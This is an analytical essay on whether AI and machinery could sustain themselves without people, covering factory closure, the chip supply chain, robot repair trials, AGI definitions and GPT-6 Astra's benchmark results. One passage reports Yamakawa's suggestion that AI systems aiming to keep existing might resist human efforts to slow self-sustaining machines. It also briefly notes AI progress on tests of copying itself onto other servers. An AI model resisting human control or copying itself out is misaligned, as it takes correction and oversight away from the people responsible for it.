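*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years instead of a complete 100-tonne seed. The first machines would make cruder ones from poor-quality alloys, and later generations would improve. At first, people on Earth would control the robots and send up the electronics. Lunar industry would make 90% of its own electronics by the third generation, 95% by the fourth, 99% by the fifth and all of them by the sixth.

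Metzger and colleagues insist on that last 1% because a growing industry needs ever more chips, and launching them would become too expensive within a few decades, even though they weigh very little. The lunar industry would therefore need its own lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. They say robots with better hands, vision and autonomy will eventually build these machines as easily as people do. They may be right, but their model assumes this. The spreadsheet tracks mass, power and production time, and doesn't simulate a robot building a lithography machine.

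*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a small spacecraft that would make only some of its own parts. It would mine asteroids and print its mechanical parts, about 47 kg per copy. The other 23 kg, including computers, sensors and solar cells, would come from Earth. The equipment for making electronics would be too heavy and complex for the probe to copy easily. Copying would end when the imported components ran out.

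Another option is to do without chips. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that making transistors there is not feasible, and proposes vacuum tubes, the glass components that early computers used in place of transistors. The Moon has suitable materials for them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) claims that a lunar system that recycled its chemicals and used some material from asteroids could reach full physical closure.

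Nobody has built such a system, and using vacuum tubes would sacrifice a lot of computing power. It is hard to imagine replacing the tens of billions of transistors in a single advanced AI processor with tubes. The factory might be able to make all its own parts, but its computers would be far too weak to run today's large AI models. An AI that depended on advanced chips would still need a way to make them.

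### Why percentages mislead

A factory with a high percentage of closure can still depend on outside supplies for parts it can't run without. At 96% closure by mass, a 100-tonne factory needs only 4 tonnes from outside to make a copy. But if those 4 tonnes contain all the computer chips, the other 96 tonnes can't work without them. The NASA team put the lunar factory's central computer at 2.2 tonnes, so a factory could make almost 98% of its own mass and still lack a central computer.

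Measuring closure by mass makes sense when the concern is launch costs. Borgue and Hein calculated that a self-copying probe with 70% closure would become cheaper to launch than ordinary probes after about 17 copies, and that 75% closure would reduce this to 7 copies. Raising closure to 90% would reduce it only to 4, partly because the parts that are hardest to make, such as microchips, tend to be light. But machines that had to maintain themselves without people would need those light parts as much as the heavy ones.

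Growth makes the parts a factory can't make more of a problem. If a 96% closed factory doubled ten times, the 1,023 new factories would need about 4,100 tonnes of imported parts in total. The imported share would still be 4%, but the system would depend on a much larger supply.

Counting automated steps can be just as misleading. Suppose that making a chip takes 1,000 necessary steps and machines do 999 of them. The process is 99.9% automated, and the company may have saved nearly all of its labour costs. But if the people who do the remaining step disappear, production stops once the factory has used up its partly finished stock.

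The final steps are also likely to be unusually hard to automate. Companies tend to automate frequent, predictable work first, because that is where machines pay for themselves. The remaining work may be fixing rare faults or making awkward repairs, so progress on the first 999 steps is a poor guide to how long the last will take.

However, whether a manufacturing step is necessary depends on the design. The NASA team cut the number of elements in its factory to 18, far fewer than the 84 in the American industrial mixture, and other engineers or a very capable AI might find a way to remove a difficult step altogether. The last step is therefore not a permanent barrier, but a person or an AI has to solve it before the system can run by itself.

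Machines would then have to keep all 1,000 steps going. If each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a breakdown that machines couldn't fix, the chain would have a 37% chance of getting through a year. Backup factories would improve the odds but add more equipment to maintain.

### From quartz to an installed server

The production of an advanced AI chip shows how many kinds of work are involved. Cotra's outline in Planned Obsolescence starts with high-purity quartz, but the purest quartz mostly goes into the crucibles that hold molten silicon. The silicon itself usually comes from more ordinary quartz rock. People still work at every stage:

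| Stage | What happens | Where people work |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Miners dig up quartz and crush it | Running and repairing diggers, blasting, checking the rock |
| Refining | Furnaces remove the oxygen, and chemical plants purify the silicon | Tending furnaces, maintaining pipes and valves, handling leaks |
| Wafer making | Machines melt the silicon, grow it into a single crystal, and slice and polish it | Preparing crucibles, servicing equipment, investigating bad crystals |
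| Chip fabrication | Machines add thin layers, print patterns on them and etch material away, many times over | Adjusting processes, cleaning and repairing tools, tracing defects |
| Testing and packaging | Machines cut up the wafer, test the chips and connect them to memory | Setting up equipment, examining failures |
| Server assembly | Workers and machines fit the chips onto boards with power supplies and cooling | Fitting parts, connecting cables, final checks |
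| Installation | Technicians put the servers into racks and connect power, cooling and networks | Lifting, wiring, replacing faulty parts |

Much of this work involves maintenance and unexpected problems. In a leading chip factory, automated carriers move wafers between machines, so a chip could go through long stretches of the process without anyone touching it. But the factory still depends on technicians to service those machines.

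The table also leaves out the supply chains for the equipment. The most advanced lithography machines come from one Dutch company, ASML. These machines produce light by firing lasers at droplets of tin and focus it with extremely precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss. To replace all their own parts, machines would have to make the lasers, mirrors, vacuum pumps and measuring instruments, as well as the tools that make those. They would also need a steady supply of chemicals, gases and clean water.

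Chip factories also need chips to control their equipment. While production continues, new chips can replace old ones, but if every factory stopped for long enough, restarting them would require stored chips. The same problem arises in Metzger and colleagues' proposal for the Moon, where the first lithography machines would contain chips from Earth.

How soon the loss of human workers would matter depends on which stage they worked in. If people stopped repairing lithography machines, production of new chips would eventually stop, but existing GPUs could keep running for years. At the illustrative failure rate of 9% a year, it would take almost eight years for half of them to fail. If people stopped maintaining the power grid and machines couldn't take over, the same GPUs could lose power much sooner, while most of them still worked.

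## How much of that work machines do today

Robots already do some of the jobs that keep data centres and factories running, mostly in trials and with people close by. Much of the evidence comes from the robots' manufacturers, who rarely publish failure rates.

### Repair

Some robots can find faults but leave the repair to people. In *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, Jacobs describes a data centre in Utah where four-legged robots patrol the equipment. Their thermal cameras can detect an overheating power unit before it causes an outage, and technicians then deal with it.

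Meta is testing robots that physically handle data centre equipment. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* and Assodigitale's *Meta testa robot per automatizzare le attività nei suoi data center* (2026) summarise press reports on the trials, which are mainly in Iowa and Ohio. The simplest machine, already in use at some sites, is a mechanical finger that presses a computer's power button when a remote operator tells it to. In Iowa, two-armed robots have worked on network cables under human supervision for about a year. In Ohio, Meta is testing an arm on a scissor lift to reseat components, or push them firmly back into their sockets. Restarting a server or reseating a part often fixes a fault without new hardware.

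Neither account gives a success rate. Both repeat an unnamed source's guess of 80%, but they apply it to different things. Assodigitale says the cable robot, if it succeeds, could take over up to 80% of some people's workload, while TechRadar says robots could replace 80% of the human roles. The difference matters because a technician who no longer handles cables may still be needed for other work.

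The robots' limitations are better documented. Meta's inventory robot also inspects faults, but its camera is greyscale and can't distinguish a green warning light from a red one. People therefore still have to check some malfunctions. Workers also complain that the autonomous robots spend too long charging.

Engineers could also redesign the hardware to make repairs easier. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes putting computers and storage into cartridges, so that a simple mechanism could pull out a failed one, fit a spare and test it. The proposal favours specialised machines over a humanoid because they have fewer ways to move, which makes them more repeatable and easier to check. If this works, machines might maintain a data centre with much less dexterity than today's server halls require. But this is only a plan. Somebody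 would have to stock the warehouse of spares, and replacing a whole repair robot would take an external arm or a visiting spacecraft.

### Replacing parts

In July 2025, the Chinese company UBTECH claimed in a post, reproduced in Antena 3's *„Roboți care construiesc roboți*, that its Walker S2 was the first humanoid robot able to change its own battery. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says in its commentary *UBTech* that the system lets the robot work almost continuously. This removes one reason for a person to attend to the robot. However, a battery designed to slide in and out is probably the easiest part to replace, and replacing a worn motor inside the robot's knee would be much harder.

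Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024) built robots that can replace a larger share of their own bodies. The robots consist of identical motorised bars called Truss Links, each with its own battery and magnetic connectors at the ends. Each bar can stretch from 28 cm to 43 cm. One bar can only crawl forwards and backwards, but several can join and move as a single robot. The robot must grow without help from outside machines, using only energy and more parts of the kind it is already made from.

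In the replacement experiment, six bars formed a pyramid with a triangular base, and the robot used a seventh as a walking stick. The robot attached itself to a spare bar, dropped the old stick, toppled over twice to get into position and lifted the spare into place. It was walking again after a little over six minutes.

A person at a keyboard controlled the bars in this and every other physical experiment. The robot also needed a slope to pick up the spare. The "dead" bar detached itself, because Truss Links are programmed to pull in their magnets and let go when their batteries run low. A bar with a jammed motor might not be able to let go, so the experiment tested a fairly easy kind of failure.

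Building the pyramid was also unreliable. The team made 37 attempts to fold one from a flat shape, adjusting the course while the operator learned the controls. The first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment. In another experiment, a finished robot reached down through a slot and lifted other bars into shape. The team ran 61 trials to explore different layouts, and three of ten attempts with the final layout succeeded. When Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs with random commands, no pyramid formed.

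People made the bars from bought components, and the materials for each bar cost more than $200. The robot can replace a bar but can't make one. Wyder and colleagues say that such machines could sustain themselves "given a continued supply of robot material".

### Manufacture

UBTECH says robots are building robots at its new factory in Liuzhou, in southern China. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that production started on 12 September 2026 and gives the company's own figures of one finished humanoid every ten minutes and a planned capacity of more than 10,000 a year.

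At full speed, the factory would finish a robot every ten minutes, but each one takes much longer to build. NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that testing alone takes over four hours, so at least 24 robots would be under test at any time. At that speed, the factory could meet its annual target of 10,000 robots in about 208 eight-hour days, without running overnight. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, far fewer than the new plant's planned output, and the plant has yet to sustain its advertised pace for a year.

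Accounts differ on what the humanoids do there. Gasgoo says they unstack, load and carry materials alongside human operators. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) says robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage. Antena 3's summary of the company's announcement says final assembly uses robot arms, rotating tables and power-assisted manipulators. A power-assisted manipulator usually takes the weight of a part while a person guides it, so people probably still do some of the assembly.

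Financiarul's *UBTECH a deschis o fabrică de până la 10.000 de roboți* describes the humanoids doing more skilled work, mainly inspection and fine screwdriving, while staff only maintain the equipment and check the processes. The article retells another website's report, and the company's own description is more modest, so the company's version is easier to believe. But even in Financiarul's version, people do the maintenance, and machines would have to take that over before the factory could run without people.

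People also work on a rival line in Foshan. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* gives the companies' figures of one robot every 30 minutes, 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps. That would be much faster than a pilot line in Shenzhen, which can assemble a robot in two hours according to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026). The Foshan line is supposed to be automated, but Xpert.Digital, an industry blog, says that engineers still adjust the workstations, wire delicate electronics by hand and clamp finished robots into their test harnesses. A blog is weak evidence by itself, but People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026), from Chinese state media, also has a photograph of staff testing robots in a Foshan workshop.

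A "dark" factory, which can run for a time with nobody on the production floor, is not necessarily self-sufficient. It could run unattended all night and still need a technician in the morning to replace a worn cutting tool. Its independence depends on how long it could keep running without visits or deliveries.

Humanoid robots also work in car plants. Response.jp's *BMW工場にヒューマノイド「Figure 03」導入…フィジカルAIで全身協調制御* (2026) describes a demonstration of the Figure 03 robot by its American maker, Figure AI, at BMW's Spartanburg plant. The robot picks sheet-metal parts out of carts and puts them in the correct slots, adjusting its movements each time because the parts may lie at odd angles or partly hide one another. It can also pull a heavy cart while moving its feet to keep its balance. The previous model helped build 30,000 cars by placing metal parts in fixed positions. Sorting is clearly harder,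 but the evidence is a demonstration by the robot's maker, with no error rate or comparison with a human worker.

MERICS reports that in January 2026 UBTECH said its Walker S2 robot was at most half as efficient as a human worker. A company has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so this is more convincing than most makers' claims, though MERICS doesn't say which tasks UBTECH measured. UBTECH hopes to reach 80% of human efficiency by 2027, but still has to improve the robot's hands and control of movement.

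Humanoids are also a very small part of factory automation. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* cites a MERICS estimate that China made about 12,800 of them in 2025, while more than two million industrial robots, mostly mechanical arms and other fixed systems, were already working there. The advantage of humanoids would be that they could take over the irregular work people now do around the fixed machines, such as repairs, but so far they mostly carry and sort things in factories.

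### Making the machines that manufacture

The Liuzhou factory assembles robots from parts that other companies supply, with more than 2,000 small components in each robot, according to Financiarul. NDTV quotes UBTECH vice president Pang Jianxin as saying it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce the complex components without China's supply chain, unless the company gave up its cost advantages. UBTECH's humanoids may help install a motor in another humanoid, but this doesn't mean they can make the motor, build the machine that winds its wire or dig the mine that supplies its copper. The factory is closer to the NASA team's robot that only had to insert a fuse than to a factory that starts with raw materials.

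Texas Instruments, an American chipmaker, has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots for its semiconductor plants, and UBTECH uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. MERICS notes that robots could end up helping to make chips for more robots, but says that UBTECH's partnerships with big technology companies have so far been limited to pilots and concept tests. The purchase doesn't show that a robot can do any particular job in a chip plant, and a robot that could carry boxes of wafers would still be far from able to repair the machine that prints them.

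### Yamakawa's ratings

Yamakawa looked at the whole job, and his 21 technologies fall into five groups:

| Group | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Hardware upkeep and copying | Self-repair, self-diagnosis, manufacturing and planned replacement, spare parts and materials, robustness and security, physical protection, self-replication |
| Resources | Energy supply, energy efficiency, acquiring resources |
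| Sensing | Recognising objects and events, advanced sensors |
| Learning | Evolutionary computing and three kinds of machine learning: self-supervised, reinforcement and transfer learning |
| Communication and cooperation | Communication networks, communication between AI agents, judgement by human ethics, judgement by ethics designed for AI, developing new ethical rules |

The language models he consulted rated each one from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that the problem could be solved within a few months to several years, 3 meant a few decades, and 5 meant that it might take more than a century. They gave separate ratings for four levels of support: people help on site, people help remotely, AI systems develop the technologies alone on Earth, and AI systems develop them alone in space. The space case assumes that people have already solved the basic problems of building a facility there.

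Yamakawa ran the ratings five times, three times with versions of ChatGPT and twice with Google's Gemini. In four of the runs, the difficulty ratings rose as human support fell and were highest in space. Self-replication, acquiring resources and developing ethics were rated among the hardest technologies. All four of these runs suggested that AI systems working alone in space would need more than a century.

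The results for Earth varied more. Two ChatGPT runs gave a century or more for many of the technologies when AI systems worked alone. The third ChatGPT run and one Gemini run gave several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethical ability. Many of the technologies might take just under a century with remote help and several decades with full help.

In the fifth run, Gemini reversed the order and rated the work easiest for AI systems alone in space. Most of its ratings for that case were 2.5, which Yamakawa interprets as self-sufficiency within a few decades. He then discussed possible reasons with Gemini, such as plentiful sunlight, stable conditions and fewer regulations. These reasons are not absurd, but he looked for them only after seeing the ratings, and chip factories need far more than sunlight.

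Yamakawa used a similar set-up for both Gemini runs, yet they gave opposite answers on whether human help makes the work easier or harder. If repeating the question can reverse the answer, the ratings can't support a precise estimate. The four runs that gave the same answer aren't really independent either, because three used versions of ChatGPT and all the models were probably trained on much of the same writing.

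There are smaller problems too. In the English version of the prompt, the two cases without people differ only in their labels, although Yamakawa held the original conversation in Japanese. He also dates all five runs to 19 July 2023, but Google didn't release Gemini until that December, so the date is probably wrong for at least the two Gemini runs.

The ratings are also old. ChatGPT's training data in the first run ended in September 2021, and all five runs came before the robot factories and data-centre trials of 2025 and 2026. Some of the learning and sensing ratings are probably too pessimistic now. The self-replication rating is much less clearly out of date, because none of the new robots makes its own hardware from raw materials.

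Yamakawa concludes that AI systems could take more than a century to become completely self-sustaining without human support, mainly because of the hardware technologies required. In the two more optimistic runs for Earth, the only technologies estimated to take more than a century were self-replication and those concerning ethics. Machines might be able to run mines and power stations without sharing human ethics, so if the ethics technologies are left out, the estimate in both runs depends on self-replication alone.

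It is also an odd case to use as a forecast, because people are building these technologies now and companies would presumably keep helping as long as it was profitable. The estimate of several decades, which assumes full human help, is closer to the actual situation, but it comes from the same unreliable ratings. In a companion paper, Yamakawa (2024) gives an even wider range for self-sustaining digital life, from several decades to a few hundred years.

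Yamakawa warns against trusting the models' predictions too much, but defends them as a starting point because human forecasts can also lack clear reasoning. The inventory is more useful than the ratings because it separates problems that are easy to lump together. For example, a robot that can change its own battery has made some progress on energy supply, but it still can't acquire the lithium for new batteries.

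He also treats intelligence and self-sufficiency as separate. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence within about a decade, long before most of his estimated dates for physical independence. In the meantime, he suggests, people could use their physical abilities as leverage, and might deliberately slow the development of self-sustaining machines to preserve that leverage. AI systems with the goal of continuing to exist might resist. His forecast about intelligence could be wrong, but on his account an AI could think better than people and still depend on them to replace its hardware.

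### Copying software

AI models have improved quickly on tests of the skills a program would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as getting access to a server and installing software there. These tests don't measure whether AI systems can make hardware, because every successful copy runs on an existing computer.

Software can also improve without waiting for physical processes. Yamakawa points out that research on learning methods speeds up as computers get faster, and an AI researcher could use one improved method to find the next. Hardware experiments don't speed up in the same way. A faster computer might help find a better way to grow a silicon crystal, but somebody still has to grow the crystal to test it.

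Better software could help maintain hardware indirectly, by making robots much better at repairs. Figure 03, for example, moves using an AI model that turns camera images directly into actions, and such models could improve. But robots would have to be tested on repairs to find out whether they had become better at them, because a model's score at installing itself on a server doesn't show whether a robot can replace a leaking pump.

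### How much of the chain this covers

The robot trials cover parts of the last of the seven stages from quartz to an installed server. Meta's machines move racks, handle cables and restart equipment, while people supervise or step in. Assodigitale also mentions start-ups developing robots to assemble servers, which is the previous stage. The Texas Instruments purchase might lead to useful work in chip fabrication, but it hasn't yet. The humanoid factories are a side branch of the chain because their robots could one day work at any stage.

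None of these results comes from a mine, a silicon refinery or a wafer plant, so they are very little help in judging whether robots could do the repairs there. Any percentage for the whole chain would be a guess, because nobody has counted all its steps or tested robots on most of them.

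## How critics separate general ability from physical self-reproduction

Under most definitions of general AI, a system can qualify even if people run every mine, refinery and chip factory it depends on. Some definitions also require the system to handle physical objects, and a few, including Ellen's, require it to keep its own hardware running without people. Critics of this last condition point out that general ability and physical self-reproduction can each exist without the other.

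### Definitions limited to cognitive tasks

OpenAI's charter, as Scientific American quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People usually read this as a condition about performance at work, with no separate physical requirement. But cleaning, building and driving are economically valuable too, so whether a program without a body could qualify depends on whether more than half of all such work is computer work. That may depend on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages. "Highly autonomous" adds no condition about upkeep, because an accountant can work without supervision in a building that somebody else maintains.

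Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI more explicitly, as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* criticises this version of the definition.

As *Defining AI Agents* explains, the framework by Morris and colleagues makes cognitive and metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality. Metacognitive abilities include knowing when to ask a person for clarification. Physical abilities make a system more general but are not required, so a chatbot could be general, and the same chatbot with a robot body would be more general. However, the framework has only two categories, narrow and general, which can't capture that difference in degree. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for having only two and proposed five levels of generality. Even their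 top level, a "fully general" system, covers only human cognitive tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they are interested in what a mind can do, not in "the quality of its actuators or sensors". (Actuators are the motors and other parts that move a robot.) Some of their questions concern physical actions, such as closing a suitcase, but the AI only has to choose the path the zip should follow. They list this omission as a limitation because some theories of intelligence include bodily skills.

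The boundary between cognitive and physical ability is less clear than these definitions suggest. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties, one of which includes controlling a body or a robot's actuators. But they argue that skill in carrying out an action is at least partly separable from the ability to decide on it. A surgeon with a broken hand, for example, can still direct an operation. They also think that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although touch and smell would help with cooking or manufacturing. They leave open how to combine the separate tests into a score, so it is unclear how much a program without a robot body would lose on their scale.

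Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, gives the body a larger role but still doesn't require it to maintain itself. He defines AGI as "a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". He rejects the idea that intelligence belongs to software alone, which he calls computational dualism after Descartes' separation of mind and body. His reasoning uses three functions:

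f₃(f₂(f₁))

Here f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. A change to f₂ or f₃ can turn success into failure even if the software stays the same. A chess program that wins on a fast computer might run out of time on a slow one.

If Bennett is right, nobody can judge a system's intelligence from its code alone. But if a technician or a robot replaces a failed drive with an identical one, f₂ stays the same. Bennett measures adaptability by the range of tasks a system can complete, so a system that could also repair itself would be more adaptable than an otherwise identical one. Self-repair adds to a system's abilities, like any other skill, but isn't a condition for being general. Bennett's artificial scientist must also perform useful experiments, some of which would need hands or a robotic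 laboratory, but human scientists also need equipment and usually buy it rather than make it.

### Definitions that include physical tasks

Minsky's machine was supposed to read Shakespeare, grease a car, "play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". His list and the coffee test both seem to be modelled on what an ordinary person can do, which for most people includes working with their hands. The coffee test is also hard to pass by memorising a routine, because the kitchen is unfamiliar. But neither the list nor the test requires the machine to produce the grease or coffee it uses, or to replace its own worn motors.

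Scientific American links the later move away from such tests to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines and vice versa. For example, a computer can do advanced mathematics, but most robots struggle to fold laundry. Mitchell says AGI eventually came to mean the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

Some researchers still include physical work in their definitions of general intelligence. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, define it as "Work on Command". In their example, a factory system is assembling one product when somebody tells it to stop and gives it a few new tools and the specification for another product. A general system would switch immediately and use what it had already learned, without engineers having to retrain it. They chose this definition because they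 regard intelligent machines as tools for automation, and retraining costs money and stops production.

Their system must also keep track of its own condition, including its battery life and how much it can lift. This helps it plan, but monitoring alone doesn't let it repair or replace its parts. Steunebrink and colleagues describe their approach as "AI as tool" rather than "AI as organism", so people would presumably service the system like any other factory equipment.

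Another option is to give general AI with a body its own name. In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) define "Embodied AGI" as the overlap between AGI and AI that has a body. The label would be redundant if every AGI had a body. They describe five levels, starting with help on a limited set of elementary tasks, and place the technology of May 2025 between the first and second.

*Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence. It argues that a body gives a system goals and lets it learn by acting on the world, which makes the system more flexible. It also claims that an embodied AI system necessarily has agency, or acts intentionally. That claim seems too strong, since a welding arm with simple image-recognition software has a body but no obvious intentions. Learning through a body also doesn't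 require maintaining it, since children learn by handling toys long before they can look after themselves.

### Other meanings of self-sufficiency

Ellen's 2023 definition and Buterin's thought experiment about a world without people both include physical self-sufficiency. Some other definitions use similar language to describe a different kind of independence.

*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes three levels of AGI and reserves the highest for a system that, once it has a goal, can "fully self-evolve without any human intervention". Systems one level below can replace people in many tasks, but creating them still takes human effort. A model could evolve in this sense by rewriting its software and training its successors on servers that people maintain.

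Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, makes self-sufficiency a condition of general intelligence, but he means that the system itself must deserve the credit for its answers. In his example, a student called Johnny, who can't do algebra, wears glasses with a hidden camera that sends the exam questions to his friend Sandy. Sandy works out the answers and dictates them through an earpiece. Johnny's answers are correct and the method behind them is sound, but they show Sandy's competence in algebra rather than his.

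Kyambadde applies the same test to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century machine that appeared to play chess but hid a chess master who chose the moves. The machine would still have failed the test if its operator had controlled it from another room or had foreseen every situation and programmed the responses in advance.

This condition is about whether the machine does its own thinking. A chess computer still chooses its own moves even if someone else has to replace its fan. Kyambadde's opening example is Tik-Tok, the clockwork man in L. Frank Baum's Oz books, who stops when his springs run down and can't wind himself up. Kyambadde says AGI research aims to build general-purpose machines like Tik-Tok. He objects to the idea that such machines could do without any form of feeling, but doesn't treat the need for winding as a reason to deny Tik-Tok intelligence.

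His condition would disqualify some machines that look physically independent. A person at a keyboard controlled the robots that Wyder and colleagues built, so that person deserves most of the credit for swapping the dead bar. But a program that solved every problem by itself would meet the condition even if technicians replaced its hardware every week.

Prompting is a less obvious kind of human help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for not stating whether good performance on request is enough for AGI. A system might answer every question well but never start a task unless somebody asked. Whether that matters is a reasonable question about autonomy, and having robots make all the system's chips would not settle it.

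### Self-reproduction without intelligence, and the reverse

Bacteria show that self-reproduction doesn't require general intelligence. Cyanobacteria can use light to build new cells from water, carbon dioxide and a few minerals. Each cell makes its own proteins, including the ones it needs to make proteins. Bacteria reproduce themselves far more completely than anything the designers of lunar factories have built, but they can't learn arithmetic or plan a journey.

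Bacteria weaken one possible reason for Ellen's definition, the idea that maintaining oneself takes an especially wide range of abilities. They don't refute the definition itself, because he also requires learning and action across many domains. The idea may be true of a machine made of chips and steel, whose parts come from mines, refineries and factories, but a bacterium does the equivalent work through chemistry that evolution supplied. How much intelligence self-maintenance takes therefore depends partly on what the thing is made of. If somebody invented computer hardware that was easy to grow, an AI running on it could become self-sufficient without getting any smarter.

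A person can also have general intelligence without being able to maintain the equipment they depend on. The physicist Stephen Hawking was almost completely paralysed for much of his career and continued to do research while other people fed him and maintained his wheelchair and speech computer. He clearly didn't lack general intelligence because he couldn't repair them. No able-bodied person could run the whole chip supply chain alone either. Nobody has all the necessary skills, from growing silicon crystals to making lithography mirrors, and a person who learned them all still couldn't do all the work.

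Several writers treat general ability and physical self-reproduction as different achievements. Yamakawa distinguishes intellect from the ability to sustain oneself. Hendrycks and colleagues list AGI separately from "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they say that some of the systems on their list could arrive before or after AGI.

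Their Self-Sustaining AI differs slightly from Ellen's self-sufficient machinery. A program that earned money online and paid a company for servers might count as acquiring resources, but it would depend on the company's technicians. "Replacement AI", also on their list, comes closer to Ellen's idea. It performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. It could make an economy self-sufficient if it did all the mining and manufacturing and the few tasks left to people were not essential.

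### Butler's clover

In Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a writer warns in a fictional treatise that machines might one day supplant people. He argues that machines can have a reproductive system even though people have to make them. He compares them to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee to carry its pollen. The bee is part of that system, he says, and people could likewise be part of the machines'. He adds that a complicated machine is less like one creature than like a society, with separate makers for its different parts.

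Butler's example shows that something can reproduce while depending on another species. By that standard, machines already reproduce, with people doing what the bees do in his example. Reproduction with help therefore can't distinguish a future general AI from today's machinery, so Ellen needs the stronger condition that no humans take part.

The comparison is limited because people do much more of the work of producing computers than bees do of producing clover. A bee carries pollen, but the clover's own tissues make the seed. People design computers, mine the metals, build the factories and repair the equipment. Their share of the work could shrink as machines took over more jobs, and might eventually be as small as the bee's.

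Even then, the machines might not last without people, just as clover that can't set seed without bees would die out if the bees disappeared. Butler asks whether something that depends on help can count as reproducing, while Ellen asks whether machinery could persist after its helpers had gone, so both can be right. The clover example shows that people don't usually require self-sufficiency before saying that something reproduces, though it doesn't show that self-sufficiency is unimportant.

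### How defenders can reply

A defender of the physical requirement can answer the Hawking example by pointing out that human bodies renew themselves. Hawking could not repair his wheelchair, but his body healed cuts and replaced blood cells. His case therefore shows that intelligence can exist without the ability to carry out repairs, but not that it can exist without any self-maintenance.

That correction is fair, but people heal without knowing how skin heals, so this renewal is not an exercise of general intelligence. Other people can also take over some of it. When a dialysis machine replaces the work of failed kidneys, technicians maintain the machine and the patient is no less intelligent. The defender could reply that the brain is different, since no outside machine has taken over all of its upkeep. That difference may matter, but we would have to learn this by studying how thought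 works, because it doesn't follow from the meaning of "general". It also wouldn't show that an AI has to mine the raw materials for its own parts.

Human bodies don't have full closure either, so if general intelligence required it, no person would be generally intelligent. The body can't make vitamin C, for example, so people have to get it from food. Engineers borrowed the word for "vitamin parts", which a machine needs but can't make for itself.

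Another possible reply is that the fair comparison is between machinery as a whole and humanity as a whole, because no person lives or works entirely alone. Humanity does run the chip supply chain. This comparison avoids what seems unfair about expecting one machine to do what no single person can. It also fits Ellen's view that the boundaries between artificial agents are partly a matter of choice.

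Comparing AI with humanity as a whole changes the standard for general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level AI" and compare AI systems with one well-educated adult, not with the combined knowledge of all such adults. If a system had to match humanity to have general intelligence, no individual person would have it either, which is far from what the phrase usually means.

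Humanity can run a supply chain because people divide the work and learn different jobs. Many copies of a general AI could also divide the work, so with suitable robots they might together become self-sufficient even though no single copy was. This comparison with humanity is a reason to expect general AI to lead to self-sufficient machinery, but not a reason to require such machinery before calling an AI general.

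A defender can also correctly say that leaving out physical work is a choice. Mitchell's history suggests that researchers made this choice partly because robots were bad at handling objects, and Scientific American adds that "intelligence" is hard to define. A company that wants to claim AGI also has an interest in a definition that its software could meet.

But this supports only the inclusion of physical tasks, since plumbers don't need to make their own pipes. As with Ellen's definition, whether an omission is reasonable depends on the purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues can leave out mining because they want to compare minds.

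### The results for GPT-6 Astra

Even a purely cognitive definition of general AI can be disputed, as the argument over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI began releasing the model in September 2026, and the argument has centred on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The AI gets no instructions, so it has to explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

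ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, each from a run with a different "harness", the software that passes a model information and manages what it can refer back to. With the standard harness, which let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 with the other harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them.

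According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score, while ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. However, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model a "meaningful step change" in performance on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch, which is a reason to be cautious about the company's own figures.

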